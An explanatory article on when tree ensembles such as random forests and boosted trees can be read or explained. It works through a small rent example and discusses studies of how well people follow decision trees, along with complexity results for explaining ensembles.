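# When tree ensembles can be read directly and when they are black boxes

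## Trees, ensembles and what it means to read one

A regression tree predicts a number by sorting cases into groups. It is built from a table of past cases, each with recorded inputs and a known outcome, by dividing the cases with yes-or-no questions about single inputs, such as whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres. Each final group, or leaf, has one predicted value, and a new case gets the value of the leaf it falls into. The depth of the tree is the largest number of questions on the way to a leaf. Classification trees work the same way but predict a class instead of a number.

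A tree ensemble adds up or averages the predictions of many trees, often hundreds. The two main families are random forests and gradient boosting. Both are popular for tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per variable. Boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on such data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

Ensembles also have a reputation as black boxes. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) attributes this to the finished model. The procedure for building a forest is easy to understand, but the finished forest has so many deep trees that going through them one by one is hard or impossible.

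### Growing one tree

The standard recipe comes from CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a program that Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman and two colleagues published in 1984. It works from the top down. For each group of cases, the algorithm tries every variable and every threshold on that variable, and keeps the cut that most reduces the squared error: the sum of squared distances between the outcomes and the average of their group. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, give the criterion as a formula. Take a group $A$ of $N$ cases with average outcome $\bar{y}_A$, and a cut at value $z$ of variable $j$ that produces a left group $L$ and a right group $R$. The gain from the cut is

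$$G(j,z) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in A}(y_i-\bar{y}_A)^2 - \sum_{i \in L}(y_i-\bar{y}_L)^2 - \sum_{i \in R}(y_i-\bar{y}_R)^2\right].$$

Six invented flats are enough to see it work. Rents are in hundreds of euros a month.

| Flat | Area (m²) | Distance to centre (km) | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 40 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 7 |
| D | 70 | 5 | 11 |
| E | 80 | 1 | 14 |
| F | 90 | 4 | 11 |

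The average rent is 9, and the squared differences from it add up to a total error of 62. A cut at 60 m² separates A, B and C, with an average of 6 and an error of 2, from D, E and F, with an average of 12 and an error of 6. The total error falls from 62 to 8, so the gain is 54/6 = 9. The algorithm makes this cut because every other one leaves a much larger error. The best cut on distance, between 1 and 2 km, leaves an error of 32.

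It then repeats the search inside each new group. Among the three large flats, distance splits better than area, because a cut at 2.5 km separates the rent of 14 from the two rents of 11 and leaves no error. If the tree stops growing there, it has depth two and three leaves. It predicts 6 for a small flat, 14 for a large flat near the centre and 11 for a large flat farther out.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best cut available at each step and never revisits earlier cuts, even if a worse first cut would have allowed a better tree overall. This matters for the later argument about how accurate single trees can be.

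### Forests and boosting

A random forest, which Breiman devised in the early 2000s, consists of many trees that differ from each other on purpose. For each tree the algorithm

- draws a fresh sample from the data, usually as large as the original and with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all;
- grows a tree on this sample, but at each split considers only a random subset of the variables and takes the best cut among those;
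- goes on splitting until the groups are very small, and does not prune the tree (cut branches back) afterwards, as CART does.

The forest's prediction is the plain average of its trees' predictions in regression, and the class that most trees predict in classification. Biau and Scornet list the regression defaults of a widely used R package: 500 trees, a third of the variables (rounded up) considered at each split, and no further splits in groups of fewer than five cases.

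With only two variables, a third of them, rounded up, is one. So in about half of the trees for the six flats, the first cut would have to be on distance, although area is a much better choice. A tree restricted in this way will often be worse than a CART tree. Averaging the trees more than makes up for this, and the usual explanation is that their individual errors partly cancel.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, think this is incomplete. They start with how a regression tree predicts, which is by averaging the outcomes of the training cases in the same leaf as the new case. Suppose two trees put a boundary at different places between the same two training cases. Both fit those cases equally well, but they disagree about a new case between the two boundaries, and averaging them gives an intermediate value that neither tree could produce. A forest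 can therefore represent smoother functions than its individual trees can, and this helps on new cases in addition to any cancelling of noise.

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. For squared error, the algorithm in *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) starts from the average outcome and computes the residuals, which are the differences between the actual outcomes and the current model's predictions. It then fits a small tree to these residuals, adds the tree to the model, and repeats.

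For the flats, the starting prediction is 9 and the residuals from A to F are −3, −4, −2, 2, 5 and 2. A tree with a single cut splits the flats at 60 m², as before, and predicts −3 for small flats and +3 for large ones. That leaves residuals of 0, −1, 1, −1, 2 and −1. The best single cut for these new residuals is at 3.5 km, with +1 for nearer flats and −1 for those farther out. After two rounds, the model starts at 9, adds 3 for large flats or subtracts 3 for small ones, then adds 1 for nearer flats or subtracts 1 for those farther out.

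The boosted model has a squared error of 2, the same as the three-leaf tree. But in the single tree, distance affects the predicted rent only for large flats, whereas in the boosted model it changes the predicted rent by the same amount for every flat. Six cases are too few to determine which model describes the rents better.

In practice, the model multiplies each new tree's output by a small learning rate before adding it to the sum. *A Ranking Approach to Genomic Selection* puts this rate between 0.001 and 1 and describes it as a guard against overfitting (fitting accidents of the sample). At a rate of 0.1, the first tree above would shift predictions by 0.3 instead of 3, and the model would need many more trees to move predictions as far.

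Every tree in a forest is a complete, if rough, model of the outcome, so a reader could examine one by itself. A boosted tree after the first few corrects the errors of earlier trees and means little in isolation. But Friedman's boosted trees are small, while forest trees are large. Biau and Scornet put the typical forest leaf at one to five cases, so a default forest on 1,000 cases has at least 200 leaves per tree and at least 100,000 in total.

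### Breiman's grades

Breiman (2001), who invented random forests, is an early and much-quoted source for the black-box label. *Statistical Modeling*, his essay on what statisticians should want from their models, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

Breiman illustrated the A+ for trees with a story from the late 1970s, when he worked on a study of why criminal cases took so long in American state courts. He used Colorado's computerised records to grow a large tree that predicted the time from arraignment to sentencing, then put it on an overhead projector and explained it to a group of judges. One split separated District N, where delays were longer, from the other districts. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on the way out he overheard one judge tell another that they had always known the people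 in District N were dragging their feet.

The story supports a narrower claim than the grade. The tree was large, and nothing suggests that the judges understood all of it. One judge took away just a single split on a variable with a familiar name.

For the prediction grades Breiman had numbers. On the smaller data sets Breiman held out a random tenth of the cases, fitted a CART tree and a forest to the rest, measured the error on the held-out tenth, and averaged over 100 repetitions. The larger data sets came with separate test cases. Four of the ten comparisons:

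| Data set | Training cases | Variables | Forest error (%) | Single-tree error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 (before holding out a tenth) | 9 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Diabetes | 768 (before holding out a tenth) | 8 | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| Glass | 214 (before holding out a tenth) | 9 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Letters | 15,000 | 16 | 3.4 | 12.4 |

These are classification problems; Breiman reported similar improvements in squared error for regression. On four of the larger data sets, Breiman also compared the forest with 18 classifiers from an earlier benchmark. The forest ranked first on all four, and the next best method had an average rank of 7.3.

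Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability without testing that grade on readers. He called tracing a vote among 100 trees a "Herculean task" and thought doctors could never interpret "a black box containing fifty trees hooked together". Both judgements are plausible, but he did not test them on readers either.

Despite the F, Breiman was willing to use forests and advised getting an accurate model first, then working out why it predicts well. On data covering 19 variables for 155 hepatitis patients, a forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. Breiman then shuffled the values of one variable at a time to see how much the forest's error grew, and found two important variables that the standard reading of the logistic regression had missed. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, credit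 this accuracy-first approach with much of the later progress in understanding forests, but recommend against the shuffling method because it can mislead when variables are correlated.

In a paper published the same year, Friedman called boosted regression trees "interpretable". A boosted model is also a sum of many trees, so the two inventors reached nearly opposite judgements about closely related models. They differed partly because Friedman supplied tools for summarising the fitted model and counted them in its favour.

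### Whether accuracy requires complexity

Breiman concluded from the grades that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods, and that simple, interpretable functions are not the most accurate (the "Occam dilemma"). In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that this conclusion is mostly false for tabular data with noisy outcomes, where cases with identical inputs can turn out differently.

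Breiman gave trees a B for prediction, but he had tested only CART trees. CART is greedy, so it may miss a more accurate small tree. In 1984, when CART was published, nobody had the computing power to search for one. Current algorithms optimise small trees directly and, according to Rudin, find accurate ones within seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

The other part of Rudin's argument against the dilemma uses Breiman's own observation that many quite different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin argues that if the set of good models is large, it probably contains some simple ones. Noise makes the set larger because it blurs the differences in accuracy that would otherwise separate the models.

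Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, offered evidence for this at the time. In his reply to Breiman's essay, he reported that an interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman considered this result an exception, while Rudin considers it typical.

Broader comparisons tend to support Rudin's view, but they leave some gaps. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. This still allows for a real loss in the last 10%. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against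 the trade-off. Their own study compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, but it includes no black-box models, so it can't settle whether the trade-off exists. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* still takes the older view that combining trees into ensembles lowers interpretability and greatly improves performance.

Breiman's table fits Rudin's account fairly well. On the diabetes data, both methods get about a quarter of cases wrong, which suggests a lot of noise, and the forest's error is only 1.1 points lower. On the letters, where the right answer is seldom in doubt, the forest cuts the error by almost three quarters. Rudin excludes problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in images, where very complex models clearly win. The glass data fit less well, because the forest still gets 22% of cases wrong but improves on the tree by 8.4 points.

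If Rudin is right, an analyst with noisy tabular data can often replace a forest with a simpler model with little loss of accuracy. That doesn't make the forest itself easier to read, and whether anyone can read it depends on what "reading" means.

### Three senses of reading, and post-hoc explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things, often without defining it. For tree ensembles, three senses are worth distinguishing.

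One way to read a model is to follow a single prediction by hand, working through every step from the inputs to the output. Single trees are very good for this because, as *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) notes, each case follows exactly one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. Lipton adds that a path can stay short while the tree grows large. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten questions per case. The default forest trained on 1,000 cases needs 500 paths of roughly eight questions each for each prediction. A patient person could answer these 4,000 or so questions and average the results, but would learn little from it.

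Reading a model can also mean knowing what it predicts for every possible case. The tree with 1,024 leaves is hard to read in this sense because nobody can hold it all in mind. The boosted model of the flats is easy to read because two step curves, one for area and one for distance, show all of it. It would still be easy to read after 500 further one-question trees, since each would only add a step to one of the curves. A reader could get any prediction from the curves, without the tedium of following it through all 502 trees by hand.

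*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) distinguishes understanding a whole model at once from understanding it part by part. It gives generalised additive models, which sum one curve per variable, as an example of the second. The distinction matters much less when the parts are few enough to draw on a page. Lipton adds the condition that the inputs must mean something to the reader. Even a perfectly clear curve explains very little if the reader doesn't know what the variable represents.

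In the remaining sense, reading a model means being able to compute correct answers to questions about it. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, give the example of a model that approves loans. Someone may want to be certain that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. To establish that, an algorithm has to cover all possible applicants rather than test a few, and the question is whether it can do so in reasonable time.

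*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for that type. One of the paper's questions is about sufficient reasons, which are sets of input values that fix the predicted class whatever the other inputs are. In its example, a journal automatically rejects every submission of more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of content, so length and font size are a sufficient reason for the rejection.

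Single trees and ensembles differ greatly by this standard. Audemard and colleagues examined nine questions about classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. For single decision trees, algorithms can answer all nine in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For random forests and boosted trees, they can answer none that fast unless P = NP, which computer scientists generally assume is false but have not disproved.

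The gap is real, but the results concern worst cases and ensembles that choose a class by voting. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) lists finding the *smallest* sufficient reason as NP-complete even for one decision tree, so that problem too has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP. Barceló and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. Even when a computer can answer a question about a model quickly, a person may not understand the model.

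Unlike all of these, a post-hoc explanation is a summary computed from a fitted model without changing the model, such as Breiman's ranking of the hepatitis variables. Almost any model can be summarized this way, including one that nobody can read. Billa and colleagues warn that such explanations are approximations and may misrepresent how the model reached its decision. That warning is fair for many methods, but even an exactly correct summary can leave out what a reader most needs to know.

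The best-known example is the Shapley value, a variable's average contribution to one prediction over all orders in which the variables can be revealed. In the three-leaf tree, flat E has a predicted rent of 14, which is 5 above the average. Shapley values that treat area and distance as independent assign 3.5 of this difference to area and 1.5 to distance. Both numbers are exact, but a reader can't tell from them that distance has no effect on the predicted rent of a small flat, which is easy to see in the tree itself.

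## Depth and number of trees: what people can follow and what computers can explain

The tree for the six flats has three leaves, so a reader can take it in at a glance. Trees grown on real data are larger, and several groups of researchers have tested at what size people start to have trouble following them. Their experiments use single trees or short lists of rules, but they are indirectly relevant to ensembles because a reader who makes mistakes with one ten-leaf tree won't get through 500 such trees one by one.

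### Experiments with single trees

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested business students who had never used such models. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence. Students did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. So a model's format affects how well people read it, even when its logic is the same.

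Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, kept to trees and varied their shape. They used 11 trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, a subject that needs only school biology. Sixty-nine people took part, most of them computer science students or data-mining researchers, and 52 of them finished all 98 questions. The first four tasks had right and wrong answers:

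| Task | What respondents did | Correct (%) | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Found the class of a given animal | 97.6 | 17.8 |
| Explain | Said which attributes would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to land in another class | 87.7 | 27.3 |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement | 96.0 | 15.9 |
| Discover | Found the unusual property of a minority within a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8 | 25.9 |

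The depth of the deepest leaf needed for the answer slowed people down most. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16 of 18, but had no effect on accuracy. In the harder tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, though not by a statistically significant amount.

The number of leaves mattered more than depth when respondents judged a tree as a whole. Across the 11 trees, the average difficulty rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with depth. Respondents had no clear preference between two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth two and the other of depth four. This fits the idea that path length limits how well people can follow one prediction, while the number of leaves limits how well they can know what a model does in every case.

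People usually want to learn something from a model they call interpretable, and the discovery task comes closest to testing that. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, even though the trees had at most 11 leaves. Data-mining experts got 89% right and students 64%, so training helps considerably. On average, respondents rated none of the 11 trees as difficult, and Piltaver and colleagues left out larger trees, partly because people rarely use them. The results therefore don't show how large a tree must be before people can't read it at all.

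A later experiment suggests that readers may not notice when it does. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49, four fifths of whom were between 18 and 30. Participants read about patients whom a decision tree had classified as at high risk of heart disease. Some explanations stated in words the one path that applied to the patient (a local explanation), while others listed every path in the tree that leads to high risk (a global explanation). Participants then marked which of the patient's features mattered to the model.

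| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Features marked wrongly (%) | Self-rated understanding (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, easy | 6 | 7 | 0.71 |
| One path, hard | 9 | 13 | 0.67 |
| All high-risk paths, easy | 6 | 19 | 0.72 |
| All high-risk paths, hard | 10 | 30 | 0.74 |

Errors rose by more than half in each case, but the ratings barely changed. The explanation that led to the most errors got the highest rating for understanding. This is a problem for any study that measures interpretability by asking people whether they understood.

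The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size, though. The hard explanations also contained counterintuitive conditions, such as a healthy weight in a rule for high risk, which the text introduced with "even if". Listing all the paths also gives participants more features to get right. The increase from 7% to 13% is therefore partly due to wording, but it isn't possible to say how much.

### How many rules are too many

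Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule: if all the conditions on the path hold, predict the value in the leaf. Several authors have proposed limits on how many rules, or how many conditions per rule, people can handle:

- Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, consider lists of more than about ten rules daunting.
- Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, stop their trees at depth four, roughly what fits on a printed page. They also cite research by Feldman according to which people can understand logical rules with five to nine elementary conditions, depending on ability.
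- Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, takes from earlier work a limit of about five clauses for a sentence that people could use in conversation.

These limits are rough and differ somewhat. A full tree of depth four has 16 leaves, which is more than ten rules and more than any tree in the animal study. But all the limits are tiny compared with an ensemble, so it hardly matters here which one is right.

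Keeping to such a limit can reduce performance less than one might expect. Zhang used data from a retailer that mailed a $10 discount to randomly chosen households out of about 177,000. The best policy that fits in a three-clause sentence earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the best black-box policy.

Presentation somewhat affects how large a tree people can follow. Yuan and colleagues found that people read rules much faster, and no less accurately, when the conditions on each variable were in the same column. In the animal study, a bad layout apparently did as much harm as six extra leaves. Respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, and on average they rated a tree with 4 leaves 1.92 points above one with 10, a diagram 2.31 above plain text, and meaningful names 1.54 above meaningless ones.

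A rule that is easy to understand may still predict poorly. Nemecek and colleagues trained a shallow tree on American data to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. One leaf predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three prior counts will reoffend, but this was true of only 60% of such defendants in new data.

### Redundant conditions on a path

Reading a path aloud is the usual way to explain a tree's prediction, but the path often contains conditions that make no difference. An illustration from the heart-disease study shows how this happens. The tree has six leaves and works like this:

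- Heavy smokers are at high risk.
- Among the rest, patients with high cholesterol are at high risk.
- Among those who remain, patients with an unhealthy body mass index (BMI) are at high risk if they drink more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, and otherwise at low risk.
- Patients with a healthy BMI are at high risk if their HDL cholesterol is high, and otherwise at low risk.

A fictional patient, Mr Bender, is not a heavy smoker, doesn't have high cholesterol, has an unhealthy BMI and drinks more than 124.5 ml a day. The tree puts him at high risk after four questions. He would still be at high risk if he were a heavy smoker or had high cholesterol. His BMI and drinking together are therefore a sufficient reason for the result, and the other two questions are redundant.

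The proportion of redundant conditions can be much higher. A tree might consist of 20 questions in a row, with a prediction of high risk at the first "yes" and low risk only if all the answers are "no". A patient whose first "yes" comes at question 20 then has a path of 20 conditions, of which only the last matters. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) found that most trees learned from public data sets contain paths with redundant conditions. This happens because every case has to pass through the question at the top of the tree, whether or not that question is relevant to it.

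For a single tree, this is easy to fix. An algorithm can go through the conditions on the path one at a time and drop each one if the remaining conditions still guarantee the class. They do if no leaf with a different class is compatible with them. The result is a sufficient reason from which no condition can be removed, although a smaller sufficient reason may exist.

Redundancy also makes the heart-disease results harder to interpret. Sivaprasad and colleagues counted every feature on the path as important, so they scored it as an error when participants left out the features after "even if". About half of the participants or more did this in the hard cases. For Mr Bender, the conditions after "even if" are the two redundant ones, so someone who left them out would still have understood well why the tree put him at high risk. If the hard trees had similar structures, some of the recorded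 errors were reasonable answers.

### From one tree to 500

A full tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves, because each further question doubles their number. An ensemble multiplies this by the number of trees:

| Depth | Leaves in one full tree | Leaves in 500 full trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512,000 |

Fitted trees are often not full, so these are maximum values. Still, 500 trees of depth six can amount to 32,000 rules with six conditions each. At ten seconds per rule, reading them once would take about 89 hours. Even then, the reader would not know the model's prediction for any case, because 500 of the rules apply to each case and the model adds or averages their outputs. Some methods extract a few of these rules to stand in for the forest, but that produces a different model.

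Depth alone can make even one tree unreadable. Lipton objects to calling trees interpretable as a class, arguing that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He offers no experiment to support this, and the studies above cover trees with at most 11 leaves. He is surely right if transparency means being able to hold the whole model in mind, since nobody can do that with 1,024 leaves, while a network with two inputs and three hidden units is at least small. But any short paths in a deep tree are still readable, and a computer can still answer most questions about the tree quickly.

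### Five questions for a computer

Even if people can't read 32,000 rules, a computer may be able to use them to answer a specific question. Bassan and colleagues worked out how hard it is for a computer to answer five questions about a single classification. Mr Bender's tree illustrates these questions. For the question about shares, the table treats each input as a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely.

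| Question | Example: Mr Bender | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee the class? | BMI and alcohol do | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How few inputs must change to alter the class? | One (alcohol) | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How small is the smallest sufficient reason? | Two inputs | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| If some inputs stay fixed, what share of all possible cases keeps the class? | Half, if smoking and cholesterol stay fixed | Polynomial time | #P-complete |
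| What is the Shapley value of an input? | One number per input | Polynomial time | #P-hard |

The labels in the last two columns show how hard each problem is. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no method always finds one in polynomial time unless P = NP. The same limit applies to coNP-complete problems, but for these a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Researchers expect $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems to remain hard even with a perfect solver for NP problems. The class #P covers counting solutions rather than finding one, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

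All five questions get harder when one tree becomes many, and in the worst case they go from easy to intractable, except the one about the smallest sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues also found no such gap between one neural network and several, because a computer can merge several networks into one that is not much larger than they are together. All five questions are already hard for a single network. By this standard, Lipton's deep tree is easier to explain than the network, unless the network has so few inputs that a computer can try every case.

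### Why small trees don't help

Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions stay hard even if no tree exceeds some constant size, so keeping each tree tiny is not enough. Their proofs show how small the trees can be, and the construction for the first question is short.

A forest can represent a logical formula made of alternatives, such as "(a and b and c) or (not a and d and e) or (not d and b and e)". Each alternative gets a tree that outputs "yes" if all three of its conditions hold and "no" otherwise. Such a tree needs three questions and has four leaves. The forest also includes two dummy trees that always output "yes", and the five trees decide by majority vote. If at least one alternative is true, there are at least three "yes" votes and the forest outputs "yes". If none is true, only the dummies vote "yes" and the forest outputs "no". A formula with $n$ alternatives needs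 $n-1$ dummies.

The forest therefore always gives the same answer as the formula. Asking whether the forest answers "yes" for every input is the same as asking whether the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete even when each alternative has only three conditions. A fast method for explaining forests of depth-three trees would also solve this problem quickly.

Trees with two questions and three leaves are enough for the smallest change that alters the class. The proof for the smallest sufficient reason relies on an earlier result about formulas whose alternatives have a constant size, and gives no specific number.

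Depth three is an ordinary setting for boosted trees, so the result applies to models that people use. It doesn't show that typical fitted models are hard to explain, because the hard forests in the proof are built to encode logic puzzles, and a forest trained on medical records may be much easier. Researchers do compute exact explanations for tree ensembles with software that solves logic and optimisation problems. The theorem means that no method is fast on every forest if P and NP differ, which is still an open question.

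### Why few trees do help

Limiting the number of trees works better. Each case falls into exactly one leaf of every tree, so an algorithm can go through all combinations of one leaf per tree. For each combination it checks whether the leaves' conditions are compatible with each other, and then counts the votes. This produces a complete list of regions with their classes, from which the answers follow:

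- A set of inputs guarantees the class if no region with another class is compatible with them.
- The smallest change is the smallest number of inputs that would have to differ for the case to land in a region with another class.
- To find the share of cases that keep the class, the algorithm adds up the sizes of the matching regions.

With $k$ trees of $m$ leaves each, there are $m^k$ combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 64 leaves have 262,144 combinations, which a computer can easily check. Ten such trees have about $10^{18}$, and 500 have about $10^{903}$. If the number of trees is fixed, $m^k$ is a polynomial in the size of the trees, and Bassan and colleagues show that four of the five questions then have polynomial-time algorithms. The exception is again finding the smallest sufficient reason. A sufficient reason from which no single input can be removed can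 still be found in polynomial time, a result they credit to Ordyniak and colleagues (2024). That earlier paper also proved part of the hardness results for forests that decide by majority vote.

This isn't true of ensembles in general. All five questions are already hard for two linear models that vote together, although a single linear model is a standard example of an interpretable model. In the proof for the first question, the two models together vote against the starting class only if some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target, and deciding whether such numbers exist is NP-complete. This difficulty doesn't arise with trees because their leaves divide the inputs into a limited number of boxes that an algorithm can list.

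The count of combinations also explains why Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. Suppose a model may have 1,024 leaves in total. Two trees with 512 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, while 128 trees with 8 leaves each have about $4 \times 10^{115}$. Many of these combinations require contradictory conditions, so the real number of regions is smaller, and much smaller when there are only a few input variables. With two variables, even 500 full trees of depth six can produce at most about 250 million regions, because all their cuts lie on a single two-dimensional grid.

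"Polynomial time for a fixed number of trees" is a weaker guarantee than it may sound, because the number of trees is in the exponent. A better running time would be a polynomial of fixed degree in the size of the model, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of trees. Computer scientists call problems that can be solved this fast fixed-parameter tractable. Bassan and colleagues show that the four questions are not fixed-parameter tractable in general, unless every problem in a class called W[1] is. A typical problem in W[1] is to find $k$ people in a large crowd who all know each other.

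If each tree has at most a constant number of leaves, the four questions become fixed-parameter tractable. Bassan and colleagues write that this allows efficient computation "even for arbitrarily large ensembles", but that can't mean ensembles with arbitrarily many trees, because one hundred trees with eight leaves each still have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of leaves.

The assumption about W[1] is stronger than P ≠ NP, and it recently lost a good part of its support. It would follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The assumption could still be true, because it doesn't imply the hypothesis.

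The practical effect on tree ensembles is small. The algorithms for a fixed number of trees don't depend on any conjecture, and the hardness results for many trees depend on P ≠ NP or similar assumptions about other complexity classes, not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It is now less certain that the exponent has to grow with the number of trees. If it doesn't, computers could explain somewhat larger ensembles than these results suggest.

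### From votes to sums

The definitions and results above apply to ensembles that choose a class. The definitions have to change for regression ensembles, which predict a number, because almost any change in the inputs alters that number a little. Bassan and colleagues suggest calling a set of inputs sufficient if fixing them keeps the prediction within a tolerance $\delta$ of its current value. They only sketch this extension and warn that some results, especially those on Shapley values, may differ.

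Questions about whether an ensemble's output stays above or below a threshold remain hard. A boosted classifier usually adds up the outputs of its trees and picks a class according to whether the sum is above or below zero. Some inputs therefore guarantee the class exactly when they keep the sum on the same side of zero, whatever the other inputs are. A landlord faces the same kind of problem when checking whether certain features of a flat guarantee a predicted rent above 1,000 euros.

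Shapley values, by contrast, are easy to compute when the inputs are treated as independent. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so an algorithm can compute them for each tree separately in polynomial time and add up the results. In the boosted model of the rents, the first tree adds 3 to the prediction for flat E because of its area, and the second adds 1 because of its distance, so the Shapley values are 3 for area and 1 for distance. Another 498 trees would only add more terms to the sums. Classification is difficult because its final step turns a sum into a class.

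Shapley values are much more common than guarantees for boosted trees, perhaps partly because they are easier to compute. An analyst may still care more about whether the prediction could cross a threshold.

### Few deep trees or many shallow ones

The advice to use a few deep trees makes sense for someone who wants a computer to produce guarantees, but it is poor advice for someone who wants to read the model. Two trees with 512 leaves each are far larger than anything respondents handled in the experiments, and the reader would also have to combine them. Bassan and colleagues also don't measure how much accuracy is lost by following the advice. Forests get much of their accuracy from averaging many trees, so cutting 500 down to two or three is likely to reduce accuracy considerably.

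An ensemble of many shallow trees can also be readable. Trees that split on the same variable can be merged, although the count of combinations treats them as separate. An ensemble of one-split trees reduces to one curve per variable, like the boosted model of the rents. This avoids part of the computational hardness, because an algorithm can find the lowest possible score by picking the worst value of each variable separately, without going through combinations of leaves.

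## Interaction order: when a whole ensemble can be drawn

One-split trees on the same variable add up to a single step curve, however many there are, as in the boosted model of the rents. A one-split tree on area has one value below its cut and another above it, so 500 such trees add up to one curve with at most 501 levels. If the 500 trees split on ten different variables, they add up to ten curves, one for each variable, with at most 510 levels in total.

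Functions of two variables add up in the same way. A tree that uses only area and distance divides the plane of possible flats into rectangles and gives each rectangle a value. Overlaying the cuts of many such trees gives a finer grid, where each cell's value is the sum of the trees' values for that cell. With 20 cuts on each variable, the grid has 21 × 21 = 441 cells, and a heatmap that colours each cell by its value shows the sum exactly. With three variables the grid is three-dimensional, and no single flat picture can show all of it.

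### The functional decomposition

Most ensembles mix parts that use one variable with parts that use several. The functional decomposition separates them by writing a model $f$ of $p$ variables as

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \sum_{j<k<l} f_{jkl}(x_j,x_k,x_l) + \dots$$

Here $f_0$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is the main effect of one variable, each $f_{jk}$ is a pair effect, and so on up to an effect of all $p$ variables. The interaction order of the model is the largest number of variables in any nonzero effect. A model of order one can be drawn as a set of curves, and a model of order two as curves and heatmaps.

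In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) traces the decomposition to a 1948 article by Wassily Hoeffding. He points out that rewriting a model doesn't change its predictions, so a reader can plot every effect of one or two variables while the model keeps its full accuracy. *GAM Forest Explanation*, by Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues, also produces curves and pair effects from a forest, but by fitting a new additive model to the forest's predictions on artificial cases, so its curves only approximate the forest.

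The same model can fit the formula in many ways. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) discusses models that multiply two variables, such as $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$. This looks like two main effects and an interaction, but it equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, which looks like an interaction with no main effects. Both versions give the same prediction for every case, so we can't use data to choose between them.

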